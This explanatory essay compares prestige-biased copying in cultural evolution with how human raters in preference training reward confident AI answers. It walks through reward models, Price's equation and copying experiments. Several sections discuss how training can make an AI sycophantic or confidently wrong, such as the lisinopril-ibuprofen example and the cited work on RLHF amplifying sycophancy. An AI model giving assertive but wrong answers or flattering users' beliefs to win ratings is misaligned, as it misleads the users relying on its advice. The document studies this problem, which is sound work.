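# Does prestige-biased copying explain why human raters reward AI answers that look authoritative?

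## Prestige-biased copying and training on human ratings

Prestige-biased copying is a preference for learning from people whom others respect, attend to or copy. The idea comes from dual inheritance theory, a branch of evolutionary research that treats human culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. Preference training is a stage in developing AI assistants in which people compare an AI's answers and the developer adjusts the AI to produce more of the kind they preferred. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

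Research on prestige-biased copying and research on training with human ratings developed separately, but both deal with people who must choose before they know enough to judge well. A novice who wants to learn hunting has to pick a teacher before being able to tell a good hunter from a lucky one. A rater, a person who scores or compares AI answers, often has to pick the better of two answers without knowing the subject. Dual inheritance theory may explain why raters sometimes favour the answer that sounds authoritative over the one that is right. But the theorists were thinking of hunters and yam growers, so applying their account to raters is an extrapolation.

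### Culture as a second inheritance

Dual inheritance theorists use "culture" to mean information that people learn from one another, by copying or being taught, and that affects their behavior. This information can evolve much as genes do, because it varies from person to person, people pass it on, and some versions spread better than others.

Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, give the example of a young hunter who does not know how long to make his arrows. He averages the lengths used by the three most successful hunters in his community. His arrows will resemble theirs, though he has not copied any single one, and the arrows of bad hunters will not affect the length he chooses. If a best length exists and everybody learns this way, arrow lengths will tend to approach it over the generations, even if nobody understands aerodynamics.

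Copying is useful when it is hard to learn things alone, and when the environment changes too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough that the last generation's knowledge still applies. The standard example is cassava, which Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, retells from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Some varieties of the root contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, and South American communities that depend on it make it safe through a process that takes several days. An individual would struggle to work out this process, because the poisoning is slow and the bitterness disappears before the cyanide does. A cook who judged by taste would stop too early, but could avoid being poisoned by following the recipe, even without understanding it.

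If so much depends on copying, learners benefit from being selective about it. The literature sorts selective copying into three families. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) uses the example of table tennis, which shows how they differ. A beginner who wants to know how to hold the paddle can try the grips she has seen and keep the one that works best. This is content bias, a preference for a behaviour because of its own features, whoever it comes from. She can also go by how common each grip is, which is frequency-dependent bias. The best-known form is conformity, as when 60% of players use one grip and 80% of beginners take it up. Or she can copy the grip of whoever wins the match, which is a bias about whom to copy. The literature calls the person copied a "model", but "demonstrator" avoids confusion with AI models.

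Prestige-biased copying belongs to the last family, along with preferences for demonstrators of a certain age, or for those who resemble the learner.

### Henrich and Gil-White's argument

The main account of prestige is Henrich and Gil-White's *The evolution of prestige* (2001). In every sort of society, people defer to certain individuals, do them favours and excuse them from duties, even when those individuals cannot force them to. Deferring has disadvantages, so evolution should have eliminated it unless the people who defer get something in return. Henrich and Gil-White argue that they get information.

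The argument begins with the difficulty of judging skill. A good hunter can go weeks without a large kill, and a mediocre one can have a lucky month. The anthropologists Kim Hill and Keith Kintigh studied this problem using more than 14,000 hunter days recorded over 27 years among the Ache of Paraguay. According to their abstract, reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *Success or Prestige?* (2009), it generally takes a large sample to tell individual men apart by skill. Data on !Kung hunters suggested that big-game hunters are even harder to tell apart. A teenager choosing a teacher has to decide from far fewer observations.

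Still, some learners will have been able to rank the hunters around them roughly, by cues such as apparent competence and health. Henrich and Gil-White need only assume that copying the highest-ranked hunters worked better than copying somebody at random. If it did, natural selection would favour learners who copied this way.

After picking the right hunter, the learner also has to get near him, because hunting well involves making bows, tracking, approaching the animal and probably many other skills that nobody can see from across the camp. The hunter can refuse company, so learners offer him respect, help and gifts in exchange for access. Henrich and Gil-White suppose that people evolved a disposition to "sycophantically ingratiate themselves" with those they had chosen to learn from.

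Once many learners behave like this, the best hunters will on average have the most people around them. A newcomer can then look at who has the most followers instead of spending months counting carcasses. This last step is prestige-biased copying proper. It depends on the earlier steps, since the crowd is worth following only because some of its members have judged skill for themselves.

The argument implies that demonstrators compete for followers, in what Chellappoo describes as a kind of market, and so have a reason to be pleasant to them. This is how Henrich and Gil-White explain why some high-status people bow their heads and deprecate themselves. The argument also implies over-copying. A learner rarely knows which of a great hunter's habits make him great, so the safest policy may be to copy all of them, including wearing a magic charm, an example from Jiménez and Mesoudi's *Prestige-biased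 social learning* (2019).

Field evidence is mixed on whether prestige is a good guide to skill and knowledge. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with a high reputation tended to have better aim, a stronger bow pull and more knowledge of animal calls, but not sharper eyesight. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one team found no significant link between men's prestige and their knowledge of medicinal plants. Jiménez and Mesoudi object that the study's measure mixed up prestige with power, and conclude that the general question is still open.

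There is also a problem internal to the mechanism, which is that late followers may be following earlier followers. Egozi and Ram put this into a formula. Newcomers choose a demonstrator one after another, and each weighs how successful a demonstrator looks against how many people have already chosen that demonstrator:

chance of choosing demonstrator j = [α × s(j) + (1 − α) × k(j)] ÷ W

Here s(j) is the apparent success of demonstrator j, k(j) is the number of newcomers who have already picked j, α is the weight on success, and W is the same sum over all demonstrators, so the chances add to one.

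If two hunters have apparent success of 0.9 and 0.6 and α is one half, the first newcomer has no crowd to look at and picks the better hunter with a probability of 60%. If three of the first four newcomers happen to pick the weaker hunter, the numerator becomes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 for the better hunter and 0.30 + 1.5 = 1.80 for the weaker one. The fifth newcomer then has only about a 35% chance of picking the better hunter, though neither hunter has changed.

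Averaged over many villages, the better hunter still has 60% of the followers, but in a single village the split can be lopsided in either direction. Egozi and Ram therefore compare success-biased copying to natural selection and prestige-biased copying to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies. Prestige speeds up the process without adding information about which hunter is better.

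### Dominance, success and two kinds of cue

"Authoritative" can describe a feared boss or a trusted doctor, but Henrich and Gil-White distinguish the boss's dominance from the doctor's prestige. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, so subordinates give way out of fear and keep their distance when they can. People freely defer to prestigious individuals, seek them out and watch them, and only this kind of deference is evidence that somebody knows something worth learning.

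Prestige also differs from success. Success-biased copying means preferring to learn from people who are seen to get good results, such as the hunter who brings home the most meat. *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) divides this into "skill bias", where the learner watches the performance itself, and "success bias", where the learner goes by accumulated signs of it, such as wealth or unusually big yams. For most purposes, the important distinction is between looking at a demonstrator's results and looking at other people's reactions to the demonstrator.

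On Henrich and Gil-White's account, people should rely on prestige only when results are hard to observe. Experiments only partly support this, though one recent result fits well. In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026), Morgan, Watson and colleagues found that people relied on prestige when they knew little about each other's accuracy, and on accuracy when they knew a lot.

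Jiménez and Mesoudi add a distinction between two sorts of short-cut. A first-order cue is a sign of competence that the demonstrator gives off, such as confidence, age, dress or a job title. A second-order cue is a sign that the learner reads from how others treat the demonstrator, for instance how often they copy that person. For a newcomer in a hunting camp, the possibilities look like this:

| What the newcomer goes by | What it is |
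|---|---|
| He tries a hunter's arrow and it flies straighter | Content bias |
| Most men in the camp use that arrow | Frequency-dependent bias, if it sways him more than in proportion |
| The hunter has brought home more meat this year | Success-biased copying |
| The hunter talks about game with great assurance | First-order cue |
| The other novices follow the hunter around | Second-order cue |

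Confidence is a reasonable cue to expertise up to a point, because people who know nothing about a subject usually have trouble talking about it well. But confidence is easy to fake, and Jiménez and Mesoudi warn that it can be used to deceive, particularly where prestige brings material rewards. Second-order cues, which show whom other people follow, are considerably harder to fake because a would-be expert would have to win over those people too. They also stay current as people change their minds about whom to follow.

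Researchers use the term "prestige-biased copying" inconsistently, so whether it covers copying a confident stranger depends on the definition. Jiménez and Mesoudi list confidence, suits and Oxford degrees among the cues of prestige. Chudek and colleagues warn that "prestige bias" is a technical term that does not refer to status in the everyday sense. They define it more strictly, as learning from whoever gets more attention or freely given deference from other learners. In their experiments with young children, the "prestigious" adult differed from the other one only in that bystanders had looked at her. By their definition, a learner who is misled by a person's confident manner, without seeing others attend or defer to that person, is not showing prestige bias.

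Chellappoo has a more basic doubt, because someone with no special bias who thinks sensibly about who is likely to have good information would often copy the same people as someone with prestige bias. Henrich and Gil-White do not dwell on whether the bias is automatic or comes from conscious reflection, so much behaviour fits both their account and the simpler one. It will be similarly hard to tell which account explains raters' behaviour.

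### From a rater's choice to a changed AI

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program that a developer has trained to predict text and then, usually, to imitate examples of good answers. Before preference training, the model can already respond to questions, and some answers to a given prompt are more probable than others. This distribution of answers is called the base policy.

Suppose a user takes lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, and asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. The developer's software draws two answers from the base policy. Answer A states flatly that the two drugs act on different systems and do not interact. Answer B explains that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys in some people, says that an occasional dose may be fine, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer A is wrong but more assertive than Answer B, which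 is right. Assertiveness here means how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is correct.

A rater with a few minutes and no training in pharmacology sees the two answers side by side, with instructions to favor helpful and truthful responses. Answer A is short and clear, while Answer B seems evasive, so the rater picks A. In the simplest version of the procedure, the software stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the rater's reasons.

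The next job is to turn choices into scores. Developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assigns each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) ÷ [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

The predicted win rate depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. With no gap, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. We can also use the formula to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If 73 out of 100 raters preferred A, then r_A − r_B is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. This gap measures how reliably people choose A over B, and it is the same whether they chose A for its accuracy or for its tone.

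Developers cannot get 100 people to compare every pair of answers an AI might ever produce. They therefore train a second program, the reward model, to predict the scores. It is typically a copy of the language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. For each stored comparison, training tries to make the following quantity small:

loss = −ln P(winner beats loser)

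At the start, the reward model might score A and B equally, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that A's score rises relative to B's. When the gap reaches 1, the loss is about 0.31. The same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons, possibly hundreds of thousands, so the model cannot just memorise that A won. Instead, it comes to give higher scores to answers with the features that winning answers tend to share. If correct answers usually win, correctness (or something that goes along with it) will raise the score, and the same is true of statements made without hedging.

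Last comes the update of the AI itself. The developer takes a large batch of prompts, has the AI generate new answers and runs them through the reward model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the AI's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Most developers do not let it chase the score without limit, because an AI that strays too far from its starting point can find odd text that the reward model overrates. So the quantity the algorithm maximises has two parts:

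average of [ r(answer) − λ × ln( new probability of the answer ÷ its probability under the base policy ) ]

The second part penalises moving away from the base policy, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a smaller λ, or longer training, the AI shifts further towards answers with high reward. The size of that shift, called the optimisation strength, largely determines whether a slight preference among raters stays slight in the finished AI.

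The next user who asks about ibuprofen and lisinopril is now somewhat more likely to get an answer like A. The same is quite possibly true for a user who asks about two other drugs that no rater saw, because the reward model has been scoring features of answers rather than individual answers.

Developers vary this procedure in many ways. Some methods use the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust the AI directly, without a separate reward model. Where a program can test an answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, developers often use the test result as the reward instead of human ratings. They still use human judgement mostly for questions without an easy test, where unfortunately raters also tend to have little evidence to judge by.

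Like the newcomer in the hunting camp, the rater cannot see quality directly but can see some readily available signs of it. The two situations also differ. The rater of answer A is judging a piece of text, not a hunter. In the standard set-up she cannot see what other raters chose, so she cannot follow the majority. She may never act on the advice about ibuprofen, and afterwards the AI's behaviour changes rather than hers. The confident wording is also hard to classify. It could be a first-order cue to the competence of whoever wrote the answer, or just a feature of the text that people like, which would make it a content bias. It is therefore unclear whether a rater's choice counts as prestige-biased copying when she cannot check the answer.

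## What the comparison claims and what it predicts

Explaining raters' errors by prestige-biased copying means treating preference training as a kind of cultural transmission, although some parts of the comparison fit badly. The rater corresponds to the learner, and the answer she chooses corresponds to the behaviour a learner selects. The training update corresponds to transmission, because it carries her choice into the AI's later behaviour.

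### Where the parts match and where they don't

| Part of the process | In the hunting camp | In preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | A novice | A rater |
| What they select | An arrow, or a way of hunting | An answer |
| Whose behaviour it is | A hunter the novice can watch | An AI, or an author the rater imagines |
| What stands in for quality | The hunter's following | Confident wording, among other things |
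| How the choice spreads | The novice copies it | The developer updates the AI |
| Who lives with the result | The novice | Users the rater never meets |

A novice who follows the wrong hunter eats less, so natural selection could have favoured novices who chose well. Raters may still bring to the job a disposition that evolved for choosing teachers, but nothing in the job keeps it accurate, because a rater who approves bad advice about ibuprofen loses nothing. Novices also defer to skilled people in exchange for access to them, whereas raters have no such reason to defer, because the AI answers everybody.

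Low stakes might even keep raters from relying on prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude from the experiments available in 2019 that people seem not to rely on prestige when a task is easy, when it doesn't matter to them, or when they gain nothing by doing it well. Rating answers about drug interactions is hard, which should make a rater rely on prestige more, but the task matters little to her personally, which should have the opposite effect. The theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger.

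The demonstrator is a bigger problem for the comparison. *Chapter 5 Biased transmission*, part of an online guide to simulating cultural evolution, defines demonstrator-based bias as taking account of any feature of the demonstrator that is not directly tied to the trait. Confident wording is part of the answer itself, so by this definition a preference for it is not a demonstrator-based bias. Both answers also usually come from the same AI, so the rater has no second demonstrator to prefer. The comparison works only with the extra but plausible assumption that the rater reads the assertive answer as if an expert had written it and the hedged one as if a novice had.

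Finally, the standard rater does not see other people's deference. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, simulated what difference this makes. Their populations had 100 members, each with one of two cultural traits. In every round, each member picked a demonstrator with a probability proportional to v^ξ, where v is the demonstrator's prestige and ξ is the strength of the bias, and copied that demonstrator's trait. In the version with first-order cues, ten members had a prestige of 10 for the whole run and the rest had 1. With ξ at 0.4, each of the ten was about 2.5 times as likely as an ordinary member to be copied. In the version with second-order cues, a member's prestige was the number of times others had already chosen that member.

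When members rarely switched traits at random, both versions settled on one trait most of the time. When each member had a 1% chance of switching per round, the first-order populations stayed mixed, while the second-order ones kept converging on one trait and then flipping abruptly to the other. Nakata and colleagues attribute this to inequality, because a few members had collected most of the prestige and any change in their behavior spread through the population. Raters who work separately and see only the text cannot produce a self-reinforcing process like this. At most they resemble the first-order version, where the cue is the same for everyone and past choices do not affect it.

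### Selection as a covariance

Cultural evolution and preference training do share some mathematics. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Suppose each type in the population has a measurable trait z and a fitness w, which is its relative number of descendants or copies. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

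Here w̄ is the average fitness, E is an average over the original population, and Δz is how much a type's copies differ from the original. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of w tend to go with high values of z. The covariance term is selection, the change that comes from some types leaving more copies than others. The other term is often called transmission, though it covers everything else that alters the trait between original and copy.

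Suppose one hunter has 70 cm arrows and another has 80 cm arrows. One novice copies the first hunter and three copy the second, so the hunters' fitnesses are 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The covariance between fitness and arrow length is 5, so selection adds 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 cm to the average length of 75 cm. If every novice also cuts his arrow 1 cm too short, transmission subtracts 1 cm. The novices' arrows are then 69, 79, 79 and 79 cm long, which average 76.5 cm.

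To find the same selection term in preference training, start from what training maximises: the average reward minus λ times the penalty for leaving the base policy. Write β for 1 ÷ λ, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation. If the AI could take on any distribution of answers whatever, the best one would be

new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × r) ÷ Z

where r is the answer's reward and Z is the average of exp(β × r) under the base policy, which makes the probabilities add to one. This is the best distribution because the quantity being maximised can be rearranged into a constant minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the AI's distribution is from this one. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

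Now take any trait g of an answer, for example a score of 1 if the answer is assertive and 0 if it is hedged. The average of g after training is E[g × exp(β × r)] ÷ Z, and before training it was E[g]. Since Z is just E[exp(β × r)], the difference is

change in average g = { E[g × exp(β × r)] − E[g] × E[exp(β × r)] } ÷ Z = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) ÷ Z

with every average taken over the base policy's answers. This is the first theorem of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were interested in agreement with users' false beliefs, but the theorem covers any trait with a limited range. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait covaries, among the answers the base policy already gives, with the exponential of optimisation strength times reward.

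Setting w = exp(β × r) and z = g gives Price's selection term, with Z as the average fitness. The transmission term is zero because each type is an exact text, and training doesn't change how assertive a given text is.

For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues give a version that is easier to read. If a share p of the base policy's answers have the trait, the change is

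p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among answers with the trait and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always answers in the same way. An AI that almost never contradicts what it knows gives training little to amplify, even if the reward is badly skewed.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the skew back to the raters. When optimisation is weak, the direction of change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer one group to the other, not on which group they prefer more often. For example, in nine kinds of question out of ten, 60% of raters might prefer the assertive answer, a log-odds of about 0.41. In the tenth kind, the assertive answer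 might recommend something obviously dangerous and only 1% might prefer it, a log-odds of about −4.6. The average is about −0.1, so weak training on these ratings would make the AI slightly less assertive, although most raters preferred assertiveness on most questions. Knowing that raters tend to like confident answers is therefore not quite enough to predict that training will produce more of them.

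This describes ideal training. In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and training algorithms only approximate the best distribution. Price's equation still holds for whatever change occurs, but an answer's fitness is no longer exactly exp(β × r).

### Indirect bias, with numbers

Accuracy can fall even if no rater dislikes correct answers, as long as raters reward a feature that wrong answers have more often. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed the cultural counterpart of this effect in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) and called it indirect bias. A learner uses one trait, the indicator, to decide whom to copy, and then picks up other traits from the same person. When the table-tennis beginner copies the winner's grip, points are the indicator, and the grip spreads because it is associated with them.

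If fitness depends only on an indicator p, so that w = a + b × p, the selection term in Price's equation for any other trait z is b × Cov(p, z) ÷ w̄. A grip will therefore spread if good players happen to use it and decline if they happen not to, whether or not it is useful.

In this example, assertiveness is the indicator and correctness is the trait that depends on the association. The base policy gives assertive answers half the time and hedged answers the other half. 50% of the assertive answers and 70% of the hedged ones are correct, so overall accuracy is 60%. The reward is 1 for being assertive plus 0.1 for being correct, and the optimisation strength β is 1.

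| Kind of answer | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive and correct | 25% | 1.1 | 38.2% |
| Assertive and wrong | 25% | 1.0 | 34.5% |
| Hedged and correct | 35% | 0.1 | 19.7% |
| Hedged and wrong | 15% | 0 | 7.6% |

Assertive answers rise from 50% to 72.7%, and accuracy falls from 60% to 57.8%. The reward for correctness is positive throughout, but it is too small to make up for the correct answers lost as training reduces hedging.

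The Bradley-Terry formula converts these rewards into choice rates. A reward of 1 for assertiveness means that raters pick an assertive answer over an equally correct hedged one 73% of the time. A reward of 0.1 for correctness means that they pick the correct one of two equally assertive answers 52.5% of the time. If the reward for correctness is 0.3, they pick the correct one 57% of the time, and training then raises accuracy to 62.6%. The break-even reward for correctness is about 0.19, so in this example raters who strongly prefer assertive answers do not lower accuracy as long as they pick the correct answer in about 55% of such comparisons.

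With weak optimisation, the change in accuracy is proportional to −0.05 + 0.24 × c, where c is the reward for correctness. The first term is the indirect bias, which equals the covariance between assertiveness and correctness. The second is the direct effect of rewarding correctness, which equals the variance of correctness (0.24) multiplied by c.

Accuracy can fall and then rise as optimisation gets stronger. With a reward of 0.1 for correctness and a strength of 2, assertive answers reach 87.7% and accuracy drops a little further, to 57.3%. At a strength of 5, nearly every answer is assertive and accuracy climbs to 62.4%, because correctness is the only thing left that changes an answer's reward. Shapira and colleagues also warn that a trait may not grow steadily, since the few highest-scoring answers count for more as strength increases. Those answers are correct in this example, but a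 real reward model may give its highest scores to answers that don't deserve them.

Indirect bias becomes a runaway process when learners acquire a taste for the indicator along with the indicator. Suppose novices admire hunters with ornate arrows, at first because skilled hunters have time to decorate them. The novices copy the hunters' methods, their ornate arrows and their admiration for ornament. The next novices see more ornament and value it more highly, and the fashion can continue after it has stopped indicating skill, or even when the arrows fly badly. *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Richerson and Boyd comparing such a process with the one that may have produced peacocks' tails.

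*First-order transition in a model of prestige bias* (Skinner, 2019) describes another loop. Evaluators examine candidates repeatedly, and those who score highest enter a prestigious class. Membership then counts in their favour at the next examination, like a prior in Bayesian inference. The weight given to membership can grow with every round, and the weight reached after many rounds jumps at a certain level of precision in the examination.

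A single round of preference training has neither loop. The raters have finished choosing before the AI changes, and they don't know which answers did well before. Later rounds could create a loop if people used to assertive AI answers became the next raters and rewarded assertiveness more, or if a developer used an AI that learned from the first ratings to judge the next batch. But runaway selection would be a separate claim that needs its own evidence, because the covariance identity describes only one step.

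### Why the arithmetic favours no explanation

The calculation works for any feature that raters reward and that correlates with errors, whatever their reason for rewarding it. If "assertive" in the example is replaced with "long" or "full of bullet points", every number stays the same. The shared equation is therefore not evidence that preference training is a case of prestige-biased copying.

In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) derives Price's equation from little more than the definitions of fitness and of an average, and describes it as a mathematical identity. Critics such as Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield object that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model when they have only restated what happened. Frank defends it by arguing that restating a change in a revealing form is useful, and he does not dispute that the equation leaves out the causes.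 Price meant it to apply to every kind of selection.

Later work has made the equation look even less specific. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to derive natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the common algorithms for training neural networks. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls Price's division an "accounting correspondence", not a law of evolution. The case that prestige explains raters' choices has to rest on psychology, by finding a prediction that the prestige account makes and other accounts do not.

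### What the prestige account predicts

Jiménez and Mesoudi list more than twenty predictions that they or others have drawn from the theory of prestige. Most are about hunters, elders and celebrities, but four of the ideas behind them carry over to raters fairly directly:

- The effect should depend on who seems to be speaking and on how other people treat that person. The same text should score higher when raters see that others defer to its author.
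- It should shrink when raters can see evidence of success, such as whether earlier advice from the same source worked.
- It should grow with the difficulty of the question, since a rater who can check an answer has no need of a stand-in for quality.
- It should follow how reliable the cue has been. Raters who have often seen confident sources turn out to be wrong should discount confidence.

On the strict definition, prestige consists of other people's attention or deference. The standard rating task shows raters neither an author nor any deference, so prestige should have no effect there. If raters who see only the text still prefer assertive answers, something else must be responsible. The broad definition, which counts confidence as a first-order cue of prestige, is consistent with that preference, but then the prestige account is hard to distinguish from the observation that people trust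 confident speakers.

The last three predictions have a different weakness, since they would hold for almost any sensible person. Someone who wants to pick the better answer will also rely on outward signs when a question is hard, ignore them when the results are known, and trust them as far as experience warrants. Chellappoo raises this doubt about prestige bias in general. She adds that the more researchers limit prestige bias to situations where relying on prestige makes sense, the less it explains beyond what they would expect of a "goal-directed agent". To explain anything more, the theory has to predict that people copy prestigious individuals more than such an agent would.

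Her discussion suggests what the surplus could look like. Someone with an automatic bias would keep following prestige even where it had nothing to do with skill, and would find it hard to report doing so. Over-copying would also carry the bias from one subject to another. For raters, the equivalent would be a famous physicist's name raising the rating of an answer about gardening, even after the experimenter had explained that the physicist knew nothing about gardening. A sensible rater would ignore the name after that explanation.

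### The rival explanations

Several better-known ideas could explain the same preference for assertive answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies three of them to people who rate AI answers.

The halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgements of particular qualities. A rater who likes an answer, for whatever reason, will also tend to find it accurate. A confident tone would then be one of many sources of a good impression, along with politeness or a neat layout.

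The second idea is that raters reward ease of reading, or processing fluency. A text that takes little effort to read seems better than an equally good text that takes more. Assertive answers may win because hedges make sentences longer and harder to follow. If so, raters are responding to readability rather than confidence, and an assertive answer that is hard to read should do badly.

The lens model is more general. It holds that a judge cannot see a quality such as accuracy directly and infers it from visible cues, each of which may be related to several qualities. Kenneth Hammond applied the model to human judgement in 1955. Researchers use it by collecting many judgements and estimating how much weight the judges gave each cue, as Chen and colleagues do with ratings of AI answers. The model can include a source's reputation, or even other people's deference, as one more cue, which makes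 it hard to refute. A prestige effect in the ratings would count against it only if the effect were larger than the cue's reliability could justify.

The confidence heuristic is the closest alternative to the prestige account. Listeners who use it take a speaker's expressed certainty as a sign that the speaker is right, without relying on anyone else's opinion of the speaker.

Optimisation of a faulty measure is a different kind of explanation because it doesn't depend on the rater's psychology. If a reward differs from what the developer wants, optimising for it hard enough will produce more of whatever it overvalues, whether the error comes from raters' psychology, their tiredness or the reward model's mistakes. The same can happen when a computer program does the scoring without any human involvement. Shapira and colleagues treat such cases as failures to specify the reward correctly,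 but treat a skewed reward learned from people as a trace of those people's preferences. The optimisation explanation is compatible with all of the others because it explains how a small bias in the ratings becomes a large one in the AI, but not where the bias came from.

| Explanation | What wins the rating | A result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige-biased copying, strictly defined | Other people's deference to the source | The same text scores higher once raters see others deferring to its author |
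| Confidence heuristic | Expressed certainty | "Certainly" beats "probably" when author, length and layout are the same |
| Halo effect | A good overall impression | A friendlier tone raises ratings for accuracy |
| Ease of reading | Effortless prose | Simpler sentences raise ratings for accuracy while certainty stays the same |
| Lens model | Any cue the rater takes as a sign of quality | The weight on each cue follows how reliable raters believe it to be |
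| Faulty measure | Anything the reward overvalues | Unwanted features grow with optimisation strength, including ones nobody connects with authority |

More than one of these results could occur, and some would support more than one row. Telling raters that a respected doctor wrote an answer could create a halo as easily as it could trigger prestige-biased copying. Asking raters about qualities unrelated to expertise would be one way to separate the two. A halo should make the doctor's answer seem friendlier as well as more accurate, while a disposition for finding good teachers gives no reason to expect higher ratings for friendliness.

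Asking raters why they chose an answer would probably give only limited evidence about whether prestige was the cause. Chen and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's argument that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements and often report a plausible theory instead. A rater might sincerely say that she chose answer A because it was more accurate, unaware that its tone had swayed her. Her unawareness would count against describing her as Chellappoo's goal-directed agent, who knows why she relies on a cue. But it would not show that prestige was the cause, because halo effects and ease of reading can also influence people without their noticing.

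## Experiments on whom people choose to copy

In some experiments, people copy those whom others copy, but more flexibly than the stronger versions of prestige-bias theory require. In the few studies where participants judged a text instead of choosing a person, prestige mostly made little difference.

### Following others when the scores are hidden

*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports the cleanest test, because the players in its online quiz created the prestige themselves. The experiment began with 269 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, in 30 groups of up to ten. Everyone in a group got the same 100 two-choice questions at the same time, with 15 seconds for each. The questions covered geography, art history, recognising languages and guessing which of two things was heavier. Players could answer alone or press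 "Ask Someone Else" and copy another group member's answer. A right answer earned a point either way, and anyone who scored over 85% won $20 on top of a $10 fee.

A player's prestige was the number of times others had copied that player during the first 40 questions. In the remaining 60, players who wanted to copy someone had to choose what information to see about the others before picking one. The three conditions, with ten groups each, differed in what copiers saw in the first round and what they could ask to see in the second.

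| Condition | Shown in round 1 | Choice in round 2 | Preference for times copied | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random player numbers | Player numbers or times copied | 83% (45–97%) | 66.9% |
| Prestige | Scores | Player numbers or times copied | 96% (79–99%) | 69.7% |
| Success | Scores | Scores or times copied | 3% (0–14%) | 69.5% |

Brand and colleagues report the preferences as log-odds. The table shows them as percentages, with 89% credible intervals in brackets. When early copying had been based on scores that players could no longer see, players nearly always asked how often others had been copied. When scores were still available, they nearly always asked for scores. Both results fit Henrich and Gil-White's theory. Players who asked how often others had been copied then chose the most-copied person about 98% of the time.

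In the control groups, the early copiers had seen only random numbers, so the record of whom they copied was no guide to skill. Brand and colleagues predicted that participants would not prefer to use this record, and found no strong evidence that they did. But the estimate was in the direction of a preference, and its interval overlapped widely with that of the prestige groups. So although the quiz is good evidence that people use a meaningful copying record, it is rather weak evidence that they ignore a meaningless one.

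The prestige cue also didn't reliably raise scores, perhaps because people copied so little. In the prestige groups, players copied on only 13.5% of second-round questions. If copying raised the chance of a right answer from 65% to 80%, copying that rarely would add about two percentage points, which is hard to detect in 30 groups. Players who copied more scored higher in the prestige and success groups, but 68 of the 225 people who finished never copied. In an earlier pilot, some participants wrote that copying felt like cheating.

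Copying prestigious people leads learners to the best demonstrators only if somebody can first recognise who the best are. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, happened to be in control groups, where nobody could see scores, so others copied them only two, three and five times.

An experiment in *Adult Learners in a Novel Environment Use Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi, 2012) suggests that people are less discerning. In it, 113 students designed arrowheads on a computer and took them on virtual hunts, and were paid more for hunting better. A student could change the arrowhead by trial and error, which used up 167 of a possible 1,000 calories, or look at five arrowheads supposedly made by other players, which used up none. Clicking on one showed how many seconds each of four other players had supposedly spent looking at it. There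 were no other players, and a computer had picked the viewing times at random. The analysis left out the 27% of students who did not believe the story.

For two seasons of 30 hunts each, the students could see only how long others had supposedly looked at each arrowhead, and they tended to choose the ones viewed longer. Atkisson and colleagues compared four arrowheads with a fifth, and this effect was statistically significant for two of the four and a trend for the other two. In the third season, the students also saw accurate recent hunting scores. They should then have switched to using the scores, but a statistical model using only viewing times predicted their choices as well as one using only scores.

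That tie doesn't show how much either cue mattered. The two cues could predict choices equally well because people relied on both, or because they didn't rely much on either. A third statistical model combined the two cues, but no model left out both as a baseline.

The students may also have relied on viewing times out of habit. By the time scores appeared, they had completed 60 hunts with viewing times as their only information about other players. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that they carried the habit into the third season, and propose repeating the experiment with scores available from the start. In the quiz, players in the success groups had copied by score for 40 questions before they could choose anything else, so part of their preference for scores could also be habit. But habit cannot explain the preference in the prestige groups, where both options were new.

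The participants also had different grounds for trusting the cue. Quiz players had taken part in the first round, so they knew what the early copiers had been able to see, but the students did not know why anyone had looked at an arrowhead for 15 seconds.

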